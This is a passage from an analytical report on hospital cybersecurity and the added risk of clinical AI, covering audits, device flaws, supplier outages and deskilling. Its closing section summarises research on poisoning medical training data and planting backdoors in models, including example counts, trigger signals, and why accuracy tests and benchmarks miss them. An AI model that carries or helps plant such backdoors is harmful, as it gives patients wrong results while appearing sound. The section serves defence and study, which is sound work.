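One system showed a list of valid usernames to people who hadn't logged in. The specialists tried likely passwords with those usernames on another system and got in. The hospital said both systems were for project management and held no patient data. All 13 web applications had some weakness, and 16 of the 255 addresses gave error messages that could help an attacker work out usernames.

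The specialists tested another hospital with more than 300 beds in August and September 2022. According to HHS OIG's *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* (2026), they sent 2,171 phishing emails, but the last 500 did not get through, leaving 1,671. Among the recipients, 108 people clicked the link, and one of them entered a username and password on the fake site. HHS OIG thought this rate too low to justify a recommendation, although the specialists needed only one login.

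The password worked on a web application for managing staff accounts, which lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). The specialists could see the employee's registered devices and the options to remove them, add others or turn off multi-factor authentication. They had agreed not to change any settings. The hospital relied on a manager or another device to approve such changes, and HHS OIG thought a skilled attacker could trick someone into approving one. The attacker could then register a device and perhaps log in to other hospital systems as that employee.

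Becker's Hospital Review overstated the result when it reported that the auditors had reached the hospital's "internal systems". The account application was open to the internet, and as far as HHS OIG knew, the systems that the specialists exploited held no patient information. The specialists demonstrated only a plausible first step in a ransomware attack.

Suppliers contributed to weaknesses at both hospitals. The north-eastern hospital had used an IT supplier's recommended settings for its two project-management systems. At the south-eastern hospital, a supplier's software update left a web application open to malicious commands, and neither the hospital's own scans nor its hired testers found the flaw. Hospitals also get most clinical AI from suppliers, so one that trusts their default settings could repeat the mistake with an AI server.

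The third hospital did much better. HHS OIG's *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls* (2026), published in June, describes a custom system that blocks unusual activity. The hospital detected the auditors' simulated attacks and flagged them as suspicious, and the auditors made no recommendations. A small hospital can evidently monitor its systems, which is one requirement for readiness. However, HHS OIG announced this audit in January 2025, more than two years after the tests at the large hospitals, so the better result may be partly due to the later date. The result also isn't typical of small providers if Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, is right that small and rural health organisations are among the most vulnerable in any critical industry.

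In mid-2026, about four years after the tests, HHS OIG still listed its five recommendations for the north-eastern hospital and its four for the large south-eastern one as unimplemented. Both hospitals had accepted the recommendations and described improvements that the auditors hadn't yet confirmed, so some of the flaws may have been fixed long ago.

### What three hospitals can tell us

HHS OIG doesn't explain in its reports on the large hospitals how it chose them. Each hospital signed the rules for its test and supplied the list of employees who would receive phishing emails. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS-OIG Audit Finds Security Gaps at Large Northeastern Hospital* says the hospital "agreed to an audit". If hospitals can decline, those with confident security teams may be more willing to take part, which would make the sample look safer than hospitals in general. The sample could also look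 less safe, if worried managers agreed because they wanted help.

Even a random sample of three hospitals would be nearly useless for estimating a national rate. Two of the three needed recommendations, and from that result alone the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 99%. The HIPAA Journal considers the north-eastern hospital's weaknesses likely to exist at similar hospitals across the country, which is a reasonable guess but can't be established by one audit.

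HHS OIG has two more audits under way and expects to finish the series in the 2027 fiscal year. If seven of ten audited hospitals had weaknesses, the share among all hospitals could still plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The series will therefore be more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes hospitals make than for estimating how many hospitals make them.

### Tests from inside the network

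At both large hospitals, the specialists attacked only from the internet and didn't try to reach scanners, image archives or the computers around them. But a ransomware gang does most of its work after it enters the network, and an AI scan reader is usually deep inside that network.

In January 2023, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tested a large health organisation's network from outside and inside, at the organisation's request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the two-week exercise. McKeon, a health security reporter, writes that CISA found no significant weakness in the internet-facing systems during the week of external testing.

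By contrast, the HIPAA Journal describes at least five routes of attack from the week of testing inside the network. One used EternalBlue, the Windows flaw that had let WannaCry spread in 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix before WannaCry appeared, but nearly six years later one of the organisation's servers still lacked it. CISA's team took control of that server with a well-known attack tool, and reused passwords gave the team access to sensitive information elsewhere. An intruder could have combined such weaknesses to take over the central system that controls the organisation's accounts and computers.

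A tester working only from outside would have given this organisation a good report, so HHS OIG's findings at the large hospitals can't show how far a real intruder would have got.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs its own hospitals, and its inspector general (VA OIG) sends teams to examine their networks on site. VA OIG's *Follow-Up Inspection of Information Security at the VA Beckley Healthcare System* (2026) reports that the West Virginia hospital system had missed deadlines for dealing with critical flaws and had outdated software on many systems. The inspectors also found serious flaws that didn't appear in the department's standard vulnerability reports, so managers who relied on those reports wouldn't have known to fix them.

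VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security* (May 2026) covers another facility. Staff there hadn't protected all the networked medical devices from the rest of the network. They didn't always check the identity of suppliers' employees before giving them access, and they didn't collect and review logs of activity in local databases.

These problems tend to persist. VA OIG's *Inspection of Information Security at the VA Spokane Healthcare System in Washington* (2026) reports that 21 of the 23 recommendations in the department-wide security audit for fiscal 2024 were repeats from earlier years. At White City in Oregon, VA OIG found outdated software that attackers could exploit, and four of its eight recommendations resembled ones it had made in 2022. VA accepted all eight in April 2026 and asked to close the one about network vulnerabilities, but VA OIG (2026) replied in June that VA still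 had no plan for fixing some of those vulnerabilities.

VA hospitals share policies and central IT staff, and the Beckley and White City visits were follow-ups to earlier inspections, so the findings can't be used to estimate how common security problems are across American hospitals. The inspections are still valuable because the inspectors had no security product to sell and could see parts of the network that outsiders can't.

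### Flawed devices, and organisations that own one

Much larger numbers come from companies that sell security products. Claroty's *State of CPS Security Report* covers 2.25 million connected medical devices at 351 health organisations in 2025. Claroty sells systems for protecting such devices, and the organisations are presumably its customers. The company looked for known exploited vulnerabilities, which attackers have used somewhere but not necessarily against a hospital.

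Claroty's best-known figure is that 99% of the organisations had devices with at least one of these flaws, but the share of devices with a flaw is far lower.

| Problem, in Claroty's data | Organisations with at least one case | Share of devices or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging device with a known exploited vulnerability | 99% | 28% |
| Imaging device with a flaw used in ransomware attacks and an insecure internet connection | 85% | 7% or 8% (Claroty gives both) |
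| Hospital information system with the same combination | nearly 60% | 20% |

When each organisation owns thousands of devices, a high percentage of organisations will almost inevitably have at least one with a flaw. The organisations Claroty studied averaged about 6,400 devices each. If one device in a thousand had a flaw, and flaws were scattered at random, 99.8% of organisations that size would have at least one. The table shows the same effect. Hospital information systems had the dangerous combination more than twice as often as imaging devices, but fewer organisations were affected, probably because each has fewer information systems than imaging devices.

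For a hospital that wants to attach AI to one scanner, 28% is therefore a better starting point than 99%. That is still high for machines that doctors depend on in emergencies. An attacker has to be able to connect to a scanner to exploit its flaw, so the figure doesn't mean that 28% of scanners could be broken into now. Claroty's figure for imaging devices that also have a ransomware-linked flaw and an insecure internet connection comes closer to measuring immediate danger.

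Claroty's summary probably contains an error. It gives the share of patient devices, such as heart monitors, that have both a ransomware-linked flaw and an insecure connection as "more than 70%". But patient devices are the largest group in the data, and Claroty describes devices with this combination as the riskiest 1% overall. The 70% is almost certainly a share of organisations.

RunSafe Security, which sells protection for the software built into devices, surveyed 551 health professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany, and 44% reported using devices with known, unpatched flaws. MedTech Dive reports that 24% of respondents' organisations had suffered a cyberattack or had someone exploit a flaw in a medical device. Of those incidents, 80% caused moderate or significant disruption to care. That is about 19% of all the organisations, but respondents decided for themselves what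 counted as moderate.

The 44% looks hard to reconcile with Claroty's 99%. The organisations in Claroty's data may be larger, and survey respondents can only report what they know. If nearly every large health organisation has a device with an exploited flaw, many of the respondents who didn't report one were probably unaware of it. Claroty's counts deserve more weight on this point because they come from actual machines. However, both companies benefit when hospitals are worried, and neither set of figures comes from a random sample.

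The official inspections confirm that hospitals have the kinds of problem the companies describe, but they don't provide a comparable percentage of flawed devices.

### Why devices stay unpatched

A hospital can update an office computer overnight, and if the update fails, someone loses a morning's work. An update to the computer inside a CT scanner could change how the scanner behaves, so the manufacturer needs to validate it, which means checking that it works with the scanner's own software, before hospitals install it. During validation, attackers may already know about the security flaw that the update fixes.

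Hospitals often can't update old devices on their own. According to Claroty, the usual obstacles are suppliers' restrictions and fear of disrupting care. Hospital technicians may lack the administrator password for a scanner, or may risk losing the manufacturer's support if they change the scanner's software.

Scanners also outlast the software they come with. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 7 in January 2020, so a scanner bought with it in 2014 lost its routine security updates after about six years, when it might still have been producing good images. A newer version of Windows may not run the scanner's software, in which case the hospital can't replace the computer without replacing the scanner too. In RunSafe's survey, 28% of respondents said their organisations used devices after the manufacturer had stopped supporting them.

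When a hospital can't install an update on a device, its staff usually record an exception, which should be temporary. *Medical Device Defence* (Allani, 2026), which draws on four years of running hospital IT infrastructure, reports that staff then tend to leave the device on the network without separating it from other machines or adding any other protection. They also tend not to revisit the exception, so it becomes permanent. Allani writes that when hospitals ask manufacturers about known flaws, the manufacturers most often don't respond.

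Allani calls this the norm, though one person's experience can't prove that. But the VA inspectors found the same pattern at Beckley, where critical flaws had gone unfixed past their deadlines without the required plans for dealing with them. Outside checks may not catch the problem either. An older HHS OIG report found that hospital accreditors would review plans for protecting networked devices if a hospital had listed device security as a risk, but hospitals rarely did.

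Hospitals now demand more security from the devices they buy. In RunSafe's survey, 84% of organisations included security in their purchasing requirements, and 56% had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025. This should make the next generation of scanners more secure, but it does nothing to secure the ones that hospitals already own and may keep for another decade.

### How network separation limits the damage

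If a hospital can't fix a flaw, it can make the flaw hard to reach by segmenting its network, which means dividing the machines into groups and restricting the traffic between them. Without segmentation, any computer can try to connect to any other, so an intruder on a receptionist's computer can probe every scanner in the building.

Technicians often create virtual local area networks, which keep groups of machines apart even when they share the same cables. They then write an access control list, which specifies which connections each group may make. For example, a CT scanner needs to fetch the day's patient list, send images to the archive and perhaps contact its manufacturer. The list can permit those connections and reject all others.

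Suppose the scanner has the EternalBlue flaw, which is in Windows file sharing. The intruder at reception tries to use it, but the network discards the request because reception has no reason to share files with a scanner. The flaw is still there, but to reach it the intruder first has to take over one of the few machines allowed to communicate with the scanner, which takes time and gives the hospital more chances to notice.

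Dividing a network into segments achieves little without access control lists to restrict traffic between them. SC Media reports that inspectors on an earlier visit to the White City facility found eight segments, holding 26 medical computers and devices, that had no such lists.

Separating devices is also slow. Technicians need to know every device and every legitimate connection it makes, and a mistaken rule could stop a scan from reaching the doctor. According to FedScoop, one of VA's goals for fiscal 2026 to 2029 is to isolate 50% of its medical devices behind modern firewalls. The others may have simpler protection, but a target of half suggests that the job is big even for an organisation with central funding and staff.

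An intruder who takes over an administrator's account may be able to change the rules that keep parts of the network separate. CISA therefore recommends pairing network separation with strong multi-factor authentication for administrators and the removal of default passwords.

### Adding an AI reader to an old scanner

The combined evidence makes it very likely that most large health organisations have at least one machine with a flaw that attackers have used before. The fourth premise is therefore well supported as a general claim, but whether it applies to a particular AI tool depends on which machines have the flaws and what they can connect to.

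A hypothetical hospital has a 12-year-old CT scanner that runs an unsupported version of Windows. It buys an AI reader and installs it on an on-site server, where the tool collects head scans from the archive, marks possible bleeds and sends the results back. Some of the weaknesses that auditors have found would seriously affect this tool, while others would hardly affect it.

| Weakness | Importance for the AI reader |
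|---|---|
| No separation between medical devices and other computers | High. An intruder on an office computer could try to reach the scanner, the archive and the AI server. |
| Exploited flaw in the scanner | High if many machines can connect to the scanner, much lower if only the archive can. |
| Reused passwords | High if the archive or AI server shares an administrator's password with another machine. |
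| No identity checks on suppliers' employees | High if the AI supplier maintains the server remotely. |
| No review of database logs | High for noticing altered results, but it doesn't make a break-in easier. |
| One employee's password stolen by phishing | Moderate. It gives an attacker a start, but the damage depends on what else that account can open. |
| Guessable passwords on a project-management website | Low, unless the website's server can connect to clinical systems. |
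| Careless disposal of paper records | None. This is a privacy problem. |

The number of audit findings is therefore a poor measure of the danger to the AI reader. A hospital with 30 weaknesses on its public websites might host the AI reader more safely than one with a single open network route from reception computers to the image archive.

Connecting the AI reader can also put other devices on the network at greater risk, even if those devices are unchanged. ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from the health department's emergency preparedness office, warns that each newly connected system and each model that handles patient data gives attackers another target. In this hospital, a technician in a hurry might put the AI server in the same network group as the scanner, then give the server an internet connection so that the supplier can update it. An attacker who broke into the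 server could then reach the scanner directly, bypassing the rules meant to protect it.

The hospital could avoid this without buying a new scanner. Its technicians could put the AI server in its own network group and let it exchange images and results only with the archive. They could open the supplier's connection only during maintenance and protect the administrator account with a unique password and multi-factor authentication. They could also log every change to the model and its settings, but someone has to read the log. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*, reports that health care security teams are stretched too thin to monitor all their new technology.

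These steps would protect the AI server from most of the hospital's other machines, but not from the archive, which it has to trust. An intruder who controlled the archive could send the AI reader altered scans, because the access control list permits that connection.

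## Reliance on suppliers and working without the systems

The AI reader in the last example ran on the hospital's own server, but many tools run on a supplier's computers. This matters for the argument's fifth premise, that AI adds to what fails in an outage, because a tool that depends on an outside company has more ways to fail. Each failure also does more harm if staff rely on the tool for work they no longer practise.

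### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, described the 2024 attack on Change to the Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024).

On 12 February, criminals used stolen login details to enter an employee remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. They moved through the network and copied data, and nine days later they encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth didn't yet know how they had got in, so it cut the connections to Change's data centres. It later paid a ransom but still had to rebuild the network and replace thousands of laptops.

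Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. *Third-Party Access Cybersecurity Threats and Precautions*, a survey of health organisations, describes long waits for medicines and patients who had to pay for care themselves. After 15 days, 99% of pharmacies could process claims again. Ten weeks after the attack, Change was handling only about 86% of its usual payments. By then UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to care providers.

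In August 2025, Change estimated that the attack had exposed the data of 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to the HIPAA Journal.

Witty said there was no evidence that the malware spread from Change to its customers. Hospitals' scanners and records kept working, so an AI scan reader would have too, but an AI billing model would have had nowhere to send its claims. The attack is better evidence about operational AI than about clinical AI, although the attack on Synnovis, the London blood-testing company, showed that losing a supplier can also stop treatment.

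### A supplier as a way into the hospital

A supplier can also give attackers a route into a hospital's network. Investigators suspect this happened at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on the French Caribbean island. On the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026, employees lost the use of their computers and telephones in what first looked like a technical fault. RCI's *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une cyberattaque, une cellule de crise déclenchée* (2026) reports that imaging was also out of service.

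*Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the attackers had encrypted the hospital's databases. The hospital suspended radiotherapy, cancelled Monday's chemotherapy and postponed some operations, consultations and scans until at least the end of the week. Couriers carried paper between departments. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued.

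Three days after the attack, France's cybersecurity agency said it appeared to be ransomware. The agency was examining whether the attackers had got in through an IT supplier that had reportedly been breached several months earlier. If they did, someone could have closed that route in the months before the attack, but this is still unconfirmed.

The hospital was moving to a new building at the time. Its managers said that the new site's computers had stronger protection and that the disruption was easier to manage there. The claim is plausible because separating systems is much easier in a new network than in an old one, though managers have a reason to praise a new building.

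If an AI supplier only receives scans and returns results, an attack on the supplier will probably just stop the service. If its technicians can log in to the hospital's servers, an attacker who takes over their accounts might get into the hospital's systems too.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Suppliers can also shut down hospital systems by accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each machine in person.

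Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on US hospitals remotely, using a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks. Every three hours it sent signals to hospitals' internet addresses and counted the replies, treating an unusually low count as a disruption. It also tested the connection points through which other programs exchange data with hospitals' health records.

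Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption just after the update. Most services (58%) recovered within six hours, but 8% were down for more than two days. The researchers tried to identify 1,098 of the affected services and found that 239 were directly involved in patient care, including image archives, fetal monitors and pages where staff view patients' records. Another 631 were irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

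The researchers found 128 failures at the health record connection points that day, compared with an average of 6 a day in the two weeks before and 10.5 in the two weeks after. The update almost certainly caused most of these failures, but some hospital systems fail on any day, so it may not have caused every disruption. The study is less informative about patients, because nobody at the hospitals confirmed what staff could still do, and the researchers didn't measure harm.

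If one of those connection points fails, an AI risk score that gets its data through it will stop working or use old data, even if the supplier's own computers are fine. The study probably missed many failures of AI tools themselves, because its method has trouble detecting services that run in the cloud.

The hospitals had installed the software to protect against attacks. Fast automatic updates close security flaws before criminals can use them, but a bad update reaches every machine at once. A hospital or supplier can reduce this risk by updating a few less important machines first. The same applies to a new version of an AI model.

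### One AI supplier for many hospitals

A supplier that runs an AI tool for a hundred hospitals may protect it much better than most of them could. It can employ people to watch its systems at night, and it has to fix each flaw only once. The hospitals' tools may still fail more often than if each hospital ran its own.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's network has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a year and the supplier's service has a 0.5% chance. A tool on the hospital's own server fails when the hospital's network does, so its risk is 1%. A hosted tool needs both the hospital's network and the supplier's service, so its risk is 1 minus 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5%. Hosting therefore raises the risk of losing the tool by about half, even though the supplier's service is half as likely to fail as the hospital's network.

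The calculation leaves out ordinary breakdowns of an on-site server, which a small hospital might take days to repair. It also covers only whether the tool is available. An intruder in the hospital's network can't easily alter a model that runs elsewhere, and the model is still intact when the hospital recovers. For a small hospital with no security team, those advantages could easily be worth a slightly higher risk of losing the tool. However, if a supplier sent out an altered model, all its customers could get wrong answers at once.

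A hosted service also fails for all its customers at once, while a hundred on-site servers would mostly fail at different times. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*, a review of AI that monitors patients at home, describes Change Healthcare as a "single point of failure" for thousands of organisations. If a hundred hospitals lost the same AI scan reader on the same night, they could still treat patients, but those that had come to depend on it would all need extra radiologists at the same time.

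Whether suppliers are better defended than hospitals is hard to establish. The American Hospital Association (2025) says that criminals took more than 80% of stolen health records from suppliers, insurers and other organisations that aren't hospitals. The association represents hospitals, so it has an interest in making this point. The figure also depends on how many records each victim holds. Change Healthcare alone accounted for about three-quarters of the 259 million people affected by hacking reported in 2024. A company that stores data for thousands of hospitals can have excellent security and still lose more records in one breach than all its customers lose in a year.

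The attack on Change Healthcare is a good reason not to judge a supplier by its size or policies. UnitedHealth said it blocked more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year, and its policy required a second proof of identity throughout the company. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) notes that experts at Change had published articles urging health organisations to take security seriously. The attackers still got in through one portal where nobody had applied the identity rule. A hospital choosing an AI supplier should therefore ask for evidence that someone has tested the systems that will handle its scans.

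### How long outages last

Four attacks on US health systems in 2026 led to outages of very different lengths.

| Health system | Start of disruption | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico | 26 October | All facilities working by 28 October |
| JPS Health, Texas | 3 August | Health record back by 14 August, patient portal two days later |
| AnMed, South Carolina | 26 July | Most access to records restored by mid-August, with 10 sites still closed |
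| Luminis Health, Maryland | Early September | All systems back by 9 October |

*10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (Hughes, 2026) reports that AnMed first closed 83 sites. Ten days later, 10 were still closed, including several outpatient imaging centres. AnMed's main hospital kept its emergency department open but diverted some patients, according to HFMA's *Hospital cyberattacks underscore growing financial and operational risks* (2026). AnMed paused cancer treatment to focus resources on emergency care, urgent care and laboratories, and sent some patients home without the usual paperwork.

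Early detection doesn't guarantee a short outage. JPS found the intrusion before it had done widespread damage and took its own network down, but its health record was still unavailable for about 11 days (Rice, 2026, *JPS brings some systems back online*). One patient said hospital doctors couldn't see the CT scan she had just had.

Luminis took more than five weeks to restore everything (Boteler, 2026, *Luminis Health says systems are back online after cyberattack*), while the University of New Mexico took two days. *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026) reports that the gang apologised and offered free decryption keys, saying it hadn't known the computers were used to help patients. The university said it paid nothing. It isn't clear whether the keys helped, but other hospitals can't count on attackers offering them.

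These cases are not a random sample, and "recovery" means something different in each. Neprash's team found an average disruption of about 16 days for attacks up to 2021. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the CrowdStrike outage, cites another source for an average hospital downtime of more than 24 days after an attack. Either average would be a poor planning target, since many outages last longer.

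The American Hospital Association (2025) advises hospitals to prepare for 30 days or longer without essential technology, including technology from suppliers. This is reasonable. Thirty days would have easily covered JPS and New Mexico, but not all of Luminis's recovery. A hospital can get through two days by postponing appointments and asking staff to work extra hours. Over a month, the postponed patients need treatment, staff get tired, and paper notes pile up for someone to enter later.

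An AI tool will probably be one of the last systems restored after an attack. Technicians have to restore the network, the health record and the archive before a tool that reads scans can receive any, and the supplier may refuse to reconnect until the hospital can show that its network is clean. A hospital that plans for 30 days without the record might therefore need to plan for 40 days without AI.

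The association wants clinical teams to write these plans, because IT staff can't decide how to give radiotherapy or diagnose a stroke without the usual equipment. The plans also have to cover systems that few people think of as computers. Straw and colleagues describe an attack on a hospital in Dax, France, that disabled the tracking of sterilised instruments. Surgeons had to cancel operations because nobody could verify that the instruments were safe.

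Small rural hospitals may get free security services from technology companies under Project Lifeline 250, a six-month trial that the White House announced in October 2026. The trial includes sending back-up devices to a hospital after an attack so that it can still provide critical care.

### Whether doctors do worse when AI is gone

Paper forms that stand in for a computer screen can't replace a skill that staff have lost. The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI tools mark possible growths on the video as the doctor works.

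*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes in detail a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

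That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. If AI was the cause, then in about 6 of every 100 patients, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found. But the researchers didn't assign patients or periods at random. According to the review, a change in the patients, the season or some other trend could explain the result, and the study covered only three months on each side in one country.

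A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Patients with a growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
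|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither their results nor those of the experienced doctors differed significantly from the starting point, after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors. Three of the experienced doctors did worse than at the start and three did better, as one would expect from chance.

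The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might fade once doctors get used to working without AI. Losing the tool would also have affected the Norwegian doctors less if, as the figures suggest, the experienced ones got no benefit from it and so never relied on it.

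However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The trial also left out growths under 5 millimetres, which doctors who are used to AI may be most likely to miss.

The timing matters most for a hospital facing an outage. The experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase came, on average, about four months after those with AI. A two-week drop in performance could disappear in an average over that period, even though an outage might last only two weeks. The Polish study is weaker but more relevant in this respect, because its doctors went back and forth between working with and without AI, which is closer to the situation of staff on the first day of an attack.

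Colonoscopy is a fairly low-risk example, because a hospital without computers will postpone most routine colonoscopies anyway. Emergency scans can't wait, and neither study covers them. The studies also don't cover doctors who have never worked without AI. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, but a future trainee might start with AI on the first day.

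### A stroke unit without its AI tool

The association asks how a hospital would diagnose a stroke if its image archive were down. An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on what the hospital did after it bought AI.

The hospital's tool checks every head scan as soon as it reaches the archive. If the tool detects signs of a stroke, it moves the scan to the front of the radiologist's queue and alerts the stroke team. The radiologist still reads every scan, spends six minutes on each and usually has three waiting.

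If the supplier's service fails one night but everything else works, a scan that the tool would have moved to the front of the queue waits about 18 minutes. Most stroke patients can avoid this delay because paramedics or emergency doctors already suspect a stroke and can phone the radiologist. In San Diego, stroke patients waited no longer than usual for their scans even when the number of confirmed strokes doubled. If staff recognise 17 of every 20 strokes from the symptoms, losing the tool delays the other 3.

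An eighteen-minute delay can matter to a stroke patient, but a hospital that had never bought the tool would have the same delay every night, so the outage only takes away the tool's benefit.

A busier hospital received 12 scans an hour on the evening shift and had two radiologists, who could each read 10 an hour. Its AI tool also drafts the reports, which cuts the reading time to four minutes a scan. One radiologist can now read 15 an hour, so the hospital moved the other to a different job. When the tool fails, the remaining radiologist goes back to 10 an hour and falls behind by 2 scans every hour. After eight hours, 16 scans are waiting, and a new one will wait 96 minutes unless someone asks for it to go first. AI has added to the harm here, because the queue would not have grown if the hospital had never installed the tool. If the remaining radiologist has also become slower or less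 accurate without AI, the delay will be longer or more strokes will be missed.

Suppose ransomware also takes down the archive. The scanner may still work and show its images on its own screen, so a radiologist can read them in the scanner room but can't compare them with the patient's earlier scans or easily send them to a specialist at another hospital. If the telephones are down too, as they were in Guadeloupe, someone has to fetch the stroke team in person.

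In this outage, no scans reach the AI supplier's service, so it makes no difference whether the service is running. At the first hospital, which kept its radiologists, AI adds almost nothing to the harm. The second hospital now has one person to read scans at the machine instead of two. If that person normally works from home, there may be nobody in the building who can read the scans, and the hospital will have to send stroke patients elsewhere.

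A hosted tool might occasionally help during an attack. If the scanner could send images straight to the supplier, doctors might view them on the supplier's phone app while the archive was down. The hospital would need a separate internet connection that it could safely leave on, and the technicians would need to have set it up beforehand.

The same comparison works for other tools. If doctors lose a program that drafts notes, they can write the notes by hand, though this takes longer. Losing a score that warns of deterioration is more serious if nurses have stopped making their own regular checks. The loss may be most serious for patients monitored at home, who have no nurse nearby to take over.

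A hospital can find out how much it depends on a tool by switching it off for a shift, with extra staff available, and measuring the delays and missed findings. Doing this regularly would also give doctors practice working without it. If the hospital can't safely switch the tool off on a planned day, it isn't ready to lose it during an attack.

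## Tampering with models and the data they learn from

An AI tool that keeps running but gives wrong answers is harder to deal with than one that goes down. Staff in a stroke unit would notice an outage, but they have no reason to switch to the backup plan while the tool seems to work. The argument's sixth premise is that attackers can cause such errors without any outage. They might feed false images or text to an intact tool, or they might change the tool itself, in any of four places.

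| Target | What it is | Access an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The scans, records or text from which a developer builds the model | A way to add or change examples, which may only mean publishing text on the internet |
| Stored model | The file of weights that makes up the finished model | Permission to change the file, or a hospital that downloads an altered copy |
| Later updates | New versions, and further training on a hospital's own cases | Access to the supplier's update system, or to the cases for retraining |
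| Reference documents | Guidelines, reports and images that a model looks up before it answers | Permission to add or edit documents |

Tampering with the data or the documents is data poisoning.

### False medical text in training data

Large language models learn from far more text than anyone could check by hand, much of it from the internet. In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, a team led by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at New York University, tested what happens when some of that text is false. The researchers used AI to write false medical articles, added them to the Pile (a popular public collection of training text), and studied models trained on the result.

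Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, cites a test in which researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words and pieces of words), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful content.

The effect is small, though remarkably cheap to produce. If the 4.8% is a relative rise, as the wording suggests, a model that used to give 100 harmful answers would now give about 105. Tangermann's headline that the whole model "becomes compromised" makes the effect sound much worse.

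More worrying, the most popular public tests of medical language models didn't detect the poisoned ones, according to NYU Langone, Oermann's hospital. Many of these tests are exam questions with fixed answers, and a model can do well on them but still give bad advice when it has to write its own answer.

Oermann's team proposed a different check, which compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. About four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful, according to figures in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025).

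In daily use, false alarms would probably make up a much larger share of the warnings because harmful passages would be rarer. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is harmful and the check wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. For every 1,000 passages, staff would get about 51 warnings, 50 of them false. The knowledge graph may not be safe either. Developers build such graphs from medical papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt one with machine-written text in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*.

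An attacker can poison web text without access to any hospital, so a ransomware gang's access to a hospital network wouldn't help, and the hospital's own security can't prevent the attack. The attacker also can't easily target one hospital, because the false text would affect everyone who uses a model trained on it.

### Backdoors, and why accuracy tests miss them

Training a model on false text about vaccines makes it somewhat worse on the subject as a whole. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally. It appears only when a chosen signal is present, such as a small mark on an image or a phrase in a patient's notes.

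*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In one common type of image-reading model, the backdoor worked on 70 to 95% of images containing the signal that triggers it.

The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. Attacks needed roughly 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the model was trained on 10,000 images or 1 million. Abtahi and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Developers usually run through the training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned examples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures, however much clean data surrounds them. A large training set therefore protects a model less than one might expect. However, the success rates come from laboratory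 tests, many of which used standard sets of ordinary photographs rather than medical scans.

A hospital might not notice a backdoor because it can leave the tool's overall accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose an AI reader is right about 95% of head scans, and an attacker plants a backdoor that makes it wrong whenever the signal appears, which happens in 0.1% of scans. Out of 100,000 scans, the sound version would get 95,000 right. The signal would appear in 100 scans, of which the sound version would get about 95 right and the altered version none. The altered version would therefore get about 94,905 scans right overall, which is still about 95%.

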